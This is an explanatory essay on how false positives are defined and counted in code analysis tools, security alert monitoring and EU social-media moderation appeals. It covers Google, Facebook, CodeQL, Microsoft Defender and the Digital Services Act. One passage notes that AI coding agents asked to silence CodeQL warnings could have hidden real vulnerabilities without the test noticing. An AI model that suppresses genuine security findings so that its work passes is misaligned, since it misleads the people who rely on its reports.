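In 2014 Google's engineers added a check for a function that inserts values into a message. The programmer writes a template with placeholders and then lists the values to fill them. Most such functions accept several kinds of placeholder, such as %d for a whole number, but this one accepted only %s. The check warned programmers who supplied more values than the function would use.

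About once a week, somebody clicked "Not useful" and reported that the check was wrong, because the number of placeholders matched the number of values. In every case the check was right, because the programmer had used a placeholder that the function didn't recognise. The team rewrote the warning to say that the function accepts only %s, and the reports stopped.

The rewording did not change what the tool detected. Before it, the warning counted as an effective false positive when a programmer rejected it and left the code alone. Afterwards, people presumably acted on the same warning about the same mistake. Similarly, 75% of the bug reports about one analyser that came through Tricorder were due to people misreading the message, and its developers dealt with them by changing the text or linking to more documentation.

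This is the best argument for Google's definition. It makes whoever writes a check responsible for making its warnings clear, so confusion gets fixed before it adds to the cycle of distrust that Coverity's founders described. Google kept its check and changed a sentence, whereas Coverity stopped looking for some of the bugs that its customers couldn't understand.

Still, the team knew what to change only because an engineer had compared each complaint with the code. The click rate would have looked the same if the check had been broken. Clicks also often came without an explanation, since people filed a bug report after only 10% to 60% of them, depending on the analyser. A team that managed its checks by click rate alone could well have switched this one off.

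The definition also limits what Google looks for. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* says that nearly all of the company's widely used checks are fairly simple. It says Google has not deployed more advanced analysis partly because teams would first have to dramatically reduce the false positives such analysis produces. The article does not estimate how many faults the simple checks miss.

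Google can probably tolerate some misses of this kind because most of its code runs on its own servers, where engineers can release a correction easily. According to the article, the balance may be different for aircraft or medical device software. For some of Google's security and privacy checks that look across the whole codebase, specialised teams, rather than the programmers, examine the results and decide whether there is a problem. Facebook measures some of its tools by a similar "action rate".

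### Filters that learn from what programmers did

If a warning is false whenever the programmer does not act on it, researchers can label thousands of warnings from a project's history without anyone having to judge each one. They have used such histories to train filters that hide the warnings programmers would probably ignore. They usually compare two versions of a program, often two years apart, and label a warning "actionable" if it has disappeared from the later version or a false alarm if it is still there.

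But a warning can disappear for many reasons. In *Which Warnings Should I Fix First?*, Kim and Ernst (2007) followed the warnings of three tools in three Java projects over one to four years. Bug fixes removed only 6% to 9% of the warnings. The rest stayed in the code or disappeared when programmers changed it for another purpose.

In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) examined filters that had looked almost perfect. The filters used 23 facts about each warning, such as its type and the age of the file. Researchers had scored them with F1, which combines how many of the warnings a filter calls actionable really are and how many of the actionable warnings it finds. The filters averaged 0.88 out of a possible 1.

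Kang and colleagues found two errors in the experiments. Some of the 23 facts described how many nearby warnings were actionable. The researchers had calculated these facts from the later version of the program, so the filter had access to the answers. Many warnings in the test had also appeared in the training data. With both errors removed, the score fell to 0.31, which was lower than the score for calling every warning actionable.

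The labels were unreliable as well. Kang and colleagues reread 1,357 warnings that had disappeared:

- 49% were actionable, in that somebody had changed the code to fix the problem.
- 13% were false alarms, according to comments in the code.
- For 38% they couldn't tell, usually because the programmer had rewritten the code for some other reason.

Warnings that remained were no better as evidence of false alarms. In 11 projects whose developers kept a list of warnings to hide, the list covered a mean of 31% and a median of 18% of the remaining warnings. Developers may never have looked at the others. When Kang and colleagues compared versions four years apart instead of two, the share of actionable warnings also rose from 40% to 54%, so some warnings labeled false alarms after two years were labeled correct after four.

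Even when a programmer writes an instruction to hide a warning, rather than just ignoring it, the warning is not necessarily false. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) found that false positives account for only a minor share of such instructions. The researchers searched 1,425 Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs, and read samples of the instructions together with the code. Programmers had also hidden warnings because of misleading suggestions or their own incorrect assumptions, and a significant number of the instructions created problems for later. A filter that treats every hidden warning as a false positive will therefore also learn to hide warnings that programmers hid for other reasons.

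Newer filters use language models but are often still trained on labels that record whether programmers acted on a warning. Aladics, Ferenc and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Static Code Analysis Reports*, trained one on about a million warnings from 102 open-source projects. They labeled a warning actionable if a later change to the project dealt with it, which was true of 13%. They argue that in well-maintained projects these labels reflect the decisions of the whole project rather than one person's taste.

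Their filter reads the warning, the line it refers to and 25 lines of code on either side. It scored 0.89 when the training and test warnings came from the same projects. On projects it had not seen before, it scored 0.31 and found only a quarter of the warnings that programmers had dealt with. Programmers who relied on it for a new project would never see the other three quarters. The gap suggests that much of what the filter had learned was specific to what particular teams tend to fix.

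Aladics and colleagues also gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, 100 warnings and some labelled examples. It scored 0.27. It identified 64% of the warnings labelled actionable, but only 17% of the warnings it called actionable had that label. This is weak evidence that the model was bad at judging code, because the test counted it as wrong when it correctly identified a fault that the project's programmers never fixed. It also had only six lines of context, which gave it little chance of guessing what a team would have time to fix.

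Other researchers have a language model investigate the warning. In 2026 Xiong and Zhang compared three such systems, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, on a standard set of test cases and on real Java projects. Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, object that a language-model filter has to run again after every scan, which can quickly become expensive, and that its reasoning may be hard to reproduce. They tried to correct the detection rules instead.

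### Judging a warning from the code

CodeQL is a widely used tool that searches programs for security vulnerabilities. Many of its rules trace data from where an outsider could enter it to an operation where it could do damage. Sajadi and colleagues ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java software and chose the ten rules that produced the most false positives. They reviewed 50 false positives from each rule, 500 in total.

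What the programmers had done about a warning played no part in the verdict. The reviewers followed the reported path through the code and recorded who could control the data, what kind of data it was, where the code ran, whether the data reached the dangerous operation, and what protection stood in the way. They then asked whether anyone could exploit the result. The main causes of the 500 false positives were:

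| Why the warning was false | Share of 500 |
|---|---|
| The program checked the data or otherwise made the attack impossible | 36.6% |
| The code ran only in tests, setup or similar settings | 29.4% |
| Only trusted people could supply the data or see the output | 27.6% |
| The program did release a lock that CodeQL thought it might keep | 5.0% |
| The operation was not dangerous in the way the rule assumed | 1.4% |

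In most cases CodeQL had found the pattern that its rule describes. In Apache Kylin, for example, text from a web request affects where the program copies a file. CodeQL correctly traced the text from the request to the copy operation, but the reviewers called the warning false because only administrators can make that request.

Anyone can check the evidence for this verdict, and the verdict doesn't change when a programmer is busy or confused. But it also depends on a decision about whom to trust. An organisation that worries about stolen administrator passwords could look at the same lines and call the warning correct. Sajadi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications depend on judgement, especially where they involve a project's assumptions about its attackers.

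They then rewrote the rules to exclude the patterns they had found. The new rules removed 409 of the 500 false positives, or 82%. This test favors the new rules, because they were written with those 500 in view and some of the exceptions name particular functions in particular projects. The new rules removed 15.8% of the wider set of results. They also removed seven of the 56 reports that pointed to known vulnerabilities. An exception for tests, examples and other code outside the working product removed some of those seven.

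Finally, they gave the job to two AI coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent received a warning that a developer had supposedly marked as false, and had to change the rule so that similar warnings would no longer appear in that project. Working from scratch, each succeeded in 14 of 50 cases. With the researchers' own exceptions as a template, Codex succeeded in 28 and Claude Code in 31.

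An attempt succeeded if the new rule ran and the unwanted warning was gone. The researchers planned a separate check for lost vulnerabilities, but all 56 known vulnerabilities came from two of the ten rules. For the other eight, an agent could have hidden a real vulnerability without affecting the results.

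## Security teams: correct alarms about legitimate activity

A filter that hides real vulnerabilities can look accurate if nobody counts the ones it hid. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two code checkers that the company built, Infer and Zoncolan. Facebook tries to count the bugs missed by Zoncolan, which looks for security holes, and judges it by that count and by how many of its reports people acted on. Security engineers read many of Zoncolan's reports before any programmer does, and they accept more false ones than programmers do.

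### The same analysis at two moments

Infer looks for crashes and similar faults in Facebook's mobile apps and in some of its server code. At first it ran nightly on the whole Android codebase. The Infer team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team thought fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, but developers fixed almost none of the issues.

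The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its warnings as comments during code review. Developers fixed over 70% of what it reported. Distefano and colleagues say that the analysis and its false positive rate were the same both times. Google counts a warning as false if the programmer does not act on it. By that definition, the false positive rate fell from nearly 100% to less than 30%.

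Facebook's developers explained that a report about old code interrupts their current work and often goes to someone who has nothing to do with that code. A comment during code review reaches the person who wrote the change while it is still fresh in their mind.

This was not a controlled experiment. The first batch was small and concerned code that people were already using, so some of its faults may have mattered less. Still, the gap is so wide that the quality of the reports probably doesn't explain it.

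The fix rate also depends on the kind of bug. Infer has a check for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them is changing it. Developers fixed only about half of the check's reports, but said they valued them because such errors are hard to track down. Coverity had dropped its checks for such errors, but Facebook engineers asked for one when they were about to split the Android app into parallel threads.

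### Who sees a security report first

Zoncolan examines the more than 100 million lines of code behind Facebook's website. Like many of CodeQL's rules, it traces data from outsiders to dangerous operations. In one example, a form builds a web address from a name the user supplies. An attacker can instead supply a path that redirects the form to the account-deletion page.

Where a report goes depends on how reliable that category of report has been:

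- For the most reliable categories, Zoncolan comments directly on the programmer's change and explains how an attacker could exploit it.
- Less reliable reports go to the security engineer on call, who has limited time. She checks them and can block the change.
- The rest go on a full list, which security engineers search when they review a project.

A security engineer who finds a false report tells Zoncolan's developers why it is false, which gives them more information than a click on "Not useful". New categories start on the full list. The Zoncolan and security teams decide together when to start applying a category to proposed changes, often after filtering out its weaker reports. By 2019 they had started applying about a third of the categories to proposed changes.

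In 2018 Zoncolan helped find more than 1,100 serious security issues. According to Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019), 46% of these went straight to the programmer, 33% went through the on-call engineer, and security engineers handled the other 21% outside the on-call rota. If Facebook had kept only the reports reliable enough to show programmers directly, it might have missed many of the other 54%.

Facebook's results with Pysa, a similar tool for the Python code that runs Instagram's servers, indicate how many false reports security engineers will accept. Pysa reported 330 issues in proposed changes. Facebook classified 49 as significant, 131 as real but less severe because of mitigating circumstances, and 150 as false. So 45% of the reports were false, or 85% if only significant issues count as correct. Facebook was happy with this trade-off, whereas only about a quarter of the Microsoft developers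 whom Christakis and Bird surveyed would have accepted even 20%.

Security engineers can also adjust the tools themselves. At Meta, Facebook's parent company, one engineer added a single filter to the results for SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query. Logozzo (2022), in *Using static analysis to scale security at Meta*, reports that this raised the signal from 20% to 70%. Such an improvement is useful only if the filter did not also remove many real vulnerabilities, so Facebook's count of misses matters.

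### Why Facebook counts misses

Distefano and colleagues follow the textbooks in defining a false positive as a report of a bug that cannot happen in any run of the program. They don't say how common false positives are, because measuring that would require people to judge every report on code that changes thousands of times a day. They can't give a miss rate either, since nobody knows how many bugs remain undiscovered.

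They use two substitutes. The first is the action rate, the share of reports that someone acted on. During code review, the action is a code change that removes the report. For reports on the full list, it can be a security engineer asking the product team for a fix. The article puts Zoncolan's action rate above 80% in one passage and "close to 80%" in another.

The second is the number of known misses. These are vulnerabilities that Zoncolan should have reported but people found another way, such as through a manual security review or a report from an outside researcher whom Facebook pays for finding bugs. After more than two years, Facebook knew of about 11. Zoncolan had found 43.3% of the severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers.

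Facebook counts the bugs a tool misses, which makes it harder to improve the tool's record simply by dropping unpopular reports, as Coverity could. Dropping them might still raise the action rate, but each real bug dropped would count as a miss once somebody found it.

This safeguard has a large gap, because Facebook counts a miss only if Zoncolan has a category for that kind of bug. In one six-month period Zoncolan found 333 severe issues, 211 in proposed changes and 122 in existing code. If the 43.3% refers to the same period, other methods found about 436, and nearly all of those must have been kinds Zoncolan did not look for. If Facebook abandoned a category, bugs of that kind would stop counting as misses, but the 43.3% would fall as other people found them. The 43.3% therefore protects better against a tool that merely pleases its users.

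### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Other security staff watch for attacks on a running network from security operations centres, where they read alarms from many tools and decide which to investigate. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners, then interviewed 21 at seven centres, five of which monitor other organisations' networks for a fee. The interviews lasted about an hour each, and the researchers sorted the answers by theme. They found their participants through senior managers, mostly in the UK and in security companies, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

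In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's impression, not a measurement: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most alarms described this way are benign triggers, meaning correct alarms about legitimate activity. One interviewee's tools kept correctly identifying outdated versions of Java, but many companies run old versions and choose to accept the risk.

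Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed staff at operations centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. They found disagreements between managers and their analysts, and also that interviewees did not consider false positives a significant problem, which surprised other researchers. The explanation may be that most unwanted alarms are correct detections, so analysts can be overwhelmed by alarms without thinking that their tools are wrong.

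The distinction isn't always clear. One customer sold an item called a "drop table", probably a folding side table. Those words are also a command that deletes part of a database, so each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection. Alahmadi and colleagues treat this as a benign condition that the rule failed to allow for. But the alarm indicated a database attack and there was none, so "false alarm" fits at least as well.

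At the centres that work for a fee, the customer often decides what counts as a false positive. One manager described reviewing past tickets with customers to learn which alarms they wanted. Another interviewee said that a customer who already knows about the activity will call the alarm a false positive. Analysts can also lack the information to judge an alarm. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

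### One login under Microsoft's scheme

Vendors of security software have built the distinction into their products. Microsoft offers analysts three main labels for an alert in its Defender software:

- "True positive" is for an alert that accurately indicates a real threat.
- "Informational, expected activity" is for an alert that is technically accurate but concerns normal behaviour or a simulated attack.
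- "False positive" is for a mistaken alert about activity that is not malicious.

Suppose an alarm goes off because an employee of a London company appears to have logged in from Brazil. The analyst phones her. If she is in Brazil on business, the alarm was accurate and the analyst labels it "expected activity". If she logged in from her desk in London and the software had the wrong location for her connection, the alarm is a false positive. If she has not logged in at all, somebody has probably stolen her password, and the alarm is a true positive. Barracuda, another security company, uses employee travel and bad location data as examples in its instructions.

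The right response depends on the verdict. The analyst should lock a stolen account, and an engineer should correct bad location data, but nothing needs fixing if the user was on a business trip.

The label also affects which alerts people want to see in future. According to Microsoft, users generally don't want to see false positives again, but alerts about expected activity can help to catch real threats. Microsoft lets analysts say that they did not need an alert without saying that it was wrong, which is evidence against the claim that alert fatigue pushes toolmakers to adopt their users' definition of a false positive.

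But Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. Its *Alert classification playbooks* calls an authorised penetration test a "benign true positive", but also defines a false positive as "confirmed non-malicious activity", which, read literally, would include the business trip. For another product, Microsoft advises customers to label an accurate but unimportant alert a true positive and then suppress it. Two analysts who follow different pages could therefore report very different false positive rates for the same alerts. Secureworks labels correct alerts about legitimate activity "True Positive: Benign".

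### Four years of alerts at a research centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured what the interviewees had described, using 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts were associated with successful attacks.

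With help from the centre's own analysts, the researchers sorted the alerts from 2020 to 2022 by cause. They classified 49% as benign triggers and 27% as attacks that failed. They could not determine the cause of the other 24%. The share of mistaken flags therefore depends on the standard:

| A flag is a mistake if... | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| it matched no real event of the kind the rule describes | 0% to 24% |
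| no attacker caused it | 49% to 73% |
| it did not belong to a successful attack | over 99.9% |

The ranges account for alerts whose cause is unknown. The lead analyst's figure of 99% is plausible under the last standard but far too high under the first.

The 49% figure depends on what the researchers counted as benign triggers. About 2.7 million of the 7 million were notices unrelated to attacks, such as reports of logging failures. Without them, benign triggers would make up about 30% of the alerts. The rest of the sorting required local knowledge. For example, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

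Yang and colleagues also checked for misses, using the team's reports on 11 successful attacks. In four of them, the network monitor raised no relevant alert, and the team learned of the attack from users or other sources. All four intruders had taken over existing accounts. Researchers log in to the centre from all over the world, so an intruder with a valid account did not stand out. One of the four used the centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The team then wrote a rule to detect mining, which later caught an internal user.

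Alert fatigue cannot explain these four misses, because there was no alarm for analysts to ignore. A different rule might have helped.

### Do tired analysts miss attacks?

Many security staff believe alert fatigue lets attackers through. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* reports on a survey in which Vectra, which sells detection software, questioned hundreds of professionals. Respondents complained that false alarms were causing burnout and letting real threats slip past. Yang (2024) cites another survey, in which 70% said managing alerts affected them emotionally. Such surveys are good evidence of how people feel, but not of how many attacks get through, since respondents can't count the ones they never noticed.

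Measuring missed attacks requires cases where somebody knows the right answer. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports such a test, run in April 2025 at one European operations centre. The researchers gave 12 analysts six real cases from the centre's own records and half an hour to judge them. Two were real attacks and four were officially false alarms. The analysts used their normal tools, and nobody told them how many were real attacks.

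The analysts gave the right verdict 60 times out of 72 (83%), but only 22 of those verdicts came with a correct explanation. On the two real attacks, 19 of 24 verdicts were right, four were wrong, and one analyst gave no answer. Security software had already blocked both attacks, which may have confused the analysts. One of the weaker performers justified a verdict by saying that the action had been prevented, so it was fine. An analyst who reasons this way is judging whether the alarm needs a response, while the researchers were asking whether it indicated a true security problem.

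The study's answer key is inconsistent about one of the four official false alarms, in which a machine kept contacting a Microsoft address used for testing internet connections. The study classifies this as a trivial false positive, but in a footnote it calls the alarm true and says the machine should never have sent such traffic. If the alarm is counted as true, the analysts gave 54 correct verdicts instead of 60, and recognised only 22 of 36 real alarms.

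The test measured how well analysts judge alarms, but not whether fatigue worsens their judgment. Every analyst saw the same six cases, two of which were real attacks, whereas in the Illinois data only one alert in 10,000 was associated with a successful attack. To isolate the effect of fatigue, researchers would have to give all analysts the same attacks, mixed with few false alarms for some analysts and many for others.

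*Cry Wolf* (2020) noted that few quantitative experiments on security analysts existed, although research on other operators had found that frequent false alarms lower their performance. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests tracking the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the fall in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. It also includes a "false positive rate", but the formula counts harmless alerts that the analyst wrongly labels malicious, so it measures the analyst's mistakes rather than the tool's.

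There is good evidence that analysts receive far more alarms than they can use, and that they misjudge some real attacks even in a short test. The evidence that the number of alarms causes these misjudgements is much weaker, and comes mostly from other occupations, surveys and incidents such as the ignored alarm at Target.

### Remedies that an intruder can exploit

Security teams usually respond to a noisy rule by adding an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An exclusion had about an 87% chance of still being in force three years after it was added.

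One of the rules detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks in Windows, which an attacker might delete to disable a computer's defences. Upgrades to Microsoft Defender also delete these tasks and then restore them, so each upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. In the note with the change, the alerts are called "FPs", for false positives. But the tasks had been deleted, so the alerts were benign positives.

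This case fits the claim about alert fatigue well. The alerts were a nuisance, so the maintainer narrowed the rule, and the record now lists correct detections as mistakes. Later readers will have less reason to ask what else the exclusion might hide.

Some exclusions are easy to abuse. Many name a program the rule should ignore. If an exclusion gives only the program's file name, an attacker can give malicious software the same name. If it specifies a protected system folder, the attacker first needs permission to write there. Dhananjeyan and U found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions that refer to a file's name or location. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection for a given attack technique. The researchers examined the text of the rules, so they can't tell how often attackers have exploited these exclusions.

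Excluding a person's normal behaviour carries the same risk. If the London employee travels often, her security team may suppress alarms about her foreign logins. Someone who steals her password can then log in from abroad without setting off that alarm.

Another approach is to rank alerts instead of hiding them. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method that gives an alert a higher score if:

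- the rule's author rated it as severe;
- many alerts occur close together on the same machine;
- those alerts are of several different kinds;
- that kind of alert is rare;
- it does not recur at regular intervals.

They applied it to eight sets of alerts, most of them from test networks. On average, a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time. Sorting by severity alone gave 72%, and a random order would give 50%.

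This is a large improvement, but with 24,000 false alerts a day, the lowest daily figure at the Illinois centre, a score of 92% would still leave about 1,900 of them above the average true alert. An intruder who uses a valid account, keeps office hours and sets off a single common alarm would also rank low by most of the five criteria, and analysts who read from the top until they run out of time might never reach that alarm. Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking on recorded data rather than on analysts at work, so its effect on fatigue is still unknown.

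Security companies increasingly use AI to sort alerts before an analyst sees them. Microsoft says its system has removed half the noise from its own analysts' queue "with 100% accuracy". To verify that, people would have to investigate a sample of the removed alerts, including those that look like an employee's ordinary work.

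## Content moderation: errors counted through appeals

Software can remove a post from a social media platform without anyone at the company ever looking at it. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok handled 91% of the restrictions it recorded in an EU database in late 2025 without human involvement. The first person to judge such a removal is often the user who wrote the post, and the company may learn of a mistake only if that user complains. Platforms and regulators therefore often measure mistakes by the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed.

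### How a removal becomes an official mistake

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets out the route by which a user can challenge a removal:

1. The platform tells the user what it has done and why, including whether it used automated tools (Article 17).
2. The user complains to the platform, free of charge and within at least six months. The platform must restore the post if it turns out to be neither illegal nor against the platform's terms, and it can't leave this decision to software alone (Article 20).
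3. The user can take the case to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator (Article 21). The body's decision is not binding, but the platform must engage with the process in good faith.

Users can also go to court, and so can people who reported a post that the platform then left up. A reversal can therefore mean that the platform removed something harmless or that it missed something harmful.

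Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer, although the nipples were blurred as the rules of its parent company, Meta, require. In December 2025, the photographer submitted a dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Ireland. The centre found that the picture complied with the rules and recommended restoring it for adults only, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Meta did so in March 2026.

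A reviewer's verdict also depends on what the user is allowed to explain. A joke or a quotation can look like abuse to someone who sees only the post. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, made promises by Meta legally binding. People who appeal will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that the changes do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

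### The same appeals, 1% or 20% wrong

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts. Users appeal 5% of the removals, or 50,000, and 20% of those appeals succeed. The platform has now admitted 10,000 mistakes. To get the share of all removals that were mistakes, it also needs to know about the 950,000 that nobody appealed:

share of removals that were wrong = (5% × 20%) + (95% × share of unappealed removals that were wrong)

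| Unappealed removals that were wrong | Mistaken removals in total | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 105,000 | 10.5% |
| 20% | 200,000 | 20% |
| 30% | 295,000 | 29.5% |

The platform can say that it has found 1% of its removals to be wrong, a critic can answer that one in five appeals succeeds, and both are correct. But the first figure equals the false discovery rate only if every unappealed removal was correct, and the second only if unappealed removals are wrong as often as appealed ones.

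By February 2026, users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, according to Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Platforms reversed about 30% of these decisions, admitting nearly 50 million mistakes. But users never contest most decisions. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied recorded 630 million restrictions in the second half of 2025 alone, almost four times as many as users had contested on all platforms.

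People have many reasons not to appeal, some of which raise the error rate among unappealed removals and some of which lower it. A spammer who knows he broke the rules may not bother, so unappealed removals could be correct more often than appealed ones. But an innocent user may also not appeal if she cares little about the post, doesn't understand the notice or expects to lose. Someone whose income depends on an account has much more reason to appeal.

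The caseload of Appeals Centre Europe shows some of this selection. In the year to March 2026, 44% of its eligible disputes came from people who wanted an account back, and only 16% from people who wanted their own content restored. Its busiest month followed what the centre calls strong engagement from user groups, so a campaign can change who appeals. Its forms were available in seven languages, which excluded some people.

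Making appeals easier can also change the overturn rate, even if the removals stay the same. The rate may rise if Meta's text box leads more people with good explanations to appeal, or fall if most of the new appeals come from people who would previously have accepted a correct removal.

### Misses and random audits

Someone who posts harmful content has no reason to complain when the platform leaves it up. Other users can report it, and in the EU they can appeal if the platform does nothing. Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* describes more than 1,000 cases in which platforms left up possible scams after a report. Appeals Centre Europe found that the content broke the platform's rules in 86% of these cases.

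This is strong evidence that the platforms handled those reports badly, but it isn't a miss rate. The cases exclude scams that the platforms removed or that nobody reported, and people who appeal probably choose clear examples.

A random audit would not depend on who appeals. In the invented example, the platform could pick 1,000 of its million removals at random and have people review them without knowing whether anyone had appealed. If the reviewers judged 110 to be wrong, the estimated error rate would be 11%, give or take about two percentage points. Appeals account for one of those 11 points, and the rest are mistakes that no appeal had exposed.

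To estimate misses, the platform would need a second sample, drawn from the posts it left up. This takes more reviewing because harmful posts are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, the platform would have to review about 100,000 to find 100 violations. Platforms can also sample views instead of posts, which gives more weight to widely seen posts.

An audit still needs someone to judge which decisions were wrong. If the company's staff misunderstand a rule in the same way that the software misapplies it, they will approve the software's mistakes. Outside reviewers with access to the same sample could check for this.

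### When the platform does not answer

Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. After looking at the content, it upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714. In the other 7,378, the platform had not sent the content, so the centre decided for the user by default, which it can do after 30 days.

| How the decisions are counted | Platform decisions overturned | Share |
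|---|---|---|
| Only cases that the centre reviewed | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
| All cases, if the platform was right whenever it sent nothing | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |
| All cases, including defaults | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |

A default decision formally favours the user but provides no evidence about whether the post broke a rule. Therefore, even if the centre judged every case it reviewed correctly, the share of these platform decisions that were wrong could be anywhere from 17% to 88%.

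Defaults affect wrongly removed posts more than posts wrongly left up. The centre can often judge a post that is still online by opening the link, but the platform may have the only copy of a removed post. About two thirds of the decisions on removed content were defaults, compared with about a third of those on content left up. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content.

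The 59% also combines two kinds of error. The centre overturned 52% of the removals and 35% of the account suspensions it reviewed, and these reversals are the possible false positives. It also reviewed more than 2,100 decisions to leave content up and overturned 63% of them. Those reversals are misses, and they make up roughly three quarters of the 1,714 total. Anyone who quotes the 59% as the share of removals that were wrong is therefore mostly counting posts that the platforms wrongly left up.

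The newest figures have the same problem. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers October 2025 to September 2026, when the centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. In the second half of that period, fraud and scams became the largest category of eligible disputes, and the 86% overturn rate for scams left online would pull up the average, so the platforms did not necessarily become worse. Google sent only two of the more than 850 pieces of content the centre requested.

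A second dispute body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives a lower figure of 72.1% for cases with a substantive legal review. In cases where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, 66% of decisions were based on missing information, and nearly all of these favored the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that such bodies are needed.

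The bodies also have a financial interest in receiving cases, because the platform pays their fees whichever side wins. There were eleven bodies in September 2026, all free to users. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that the fees reward quantity over quality. A body known for siding with users might attract more cases, although this doesn't show that any body has skewed its decisions.

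Platforms do not always restore a post when a user wins a dispute. In almost 90% of the TikTok cases handled by the dispute body User Rights, the content was ultimately treated as User Rights had recommended, compared with about 13% of cases on Meta's platforms. The dispute body therefore considers many removals mistakes, while the company that could reverse them does not.

### What the law means by an error

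Article 15 of the Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report directly on their automated moderation tools, including indicators of their accuracy and "the possible rate of error." Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that the word "accuracy" was too vague. Taken literally, it means the share of all decisions that are correct, which is uninformative when nearly every post is harmless. The Act also does not specify which posts a platform should test its tools on or what counts as a correct decision.

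The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) settled part of this. Platforms now fill in a standard template that asks for three numbers:

- Accuracy, the share of decisions that were correct.
- Precision, the share of removals that were correct. Subtracting it from 100% gives the false discovery rate.
- Recall, or the detection rate: the share of violating content that the tool caught.

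The false positive rate appears only in a list of further measures that a platform may describe. Platforms must explain how they calculated their numbers, but the instructions for these fields don't specify who should judge the removals. One platform could have its own moderators review a random sample of removals, and another could count a removal as wrong only if an appeal succeeded. In the invented example, the second method would give a precision of 99% even if a fifth of the removals were mistakes.

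The first reports on this template came out in 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the numbers from eight platforms. Most are close to perfect, but together they suggest that the platforms measured very different things. If a platform calculated all three on the same set of items, they also determine how much of that set broke the rules. Each violating item adds, on average, the miss rate plus a certain number of wrong removals to the total of errors, so:

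violating share = (1 − accuracy) / (miss rate + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | False discovery rate | Miss rate | Violating share implied by these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 4% | 48% | under 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 13.7% | 99.9% | 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 6% | 5% | 145%, which is impossible |

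Facebook and YouTube seem to have counted nearly all content on their platforms, where violations are rare. TikTok's and X's numbers fit a set in which most items broke the rules, perhaps because their tools had already flagged the items as suspicious. Snapchat's three numbers can't all come from one set, so it may have averaged several systems or used different samples.

YouTube's figures show why Wei and colleagues distrusted accuracy as a measure. Its tools caught 0.15% of the user content that broke the rules, yet their accuracy was 98.9%. If about 1% of the content broke the rules, a tool that removed nothing would have been about as accurate.

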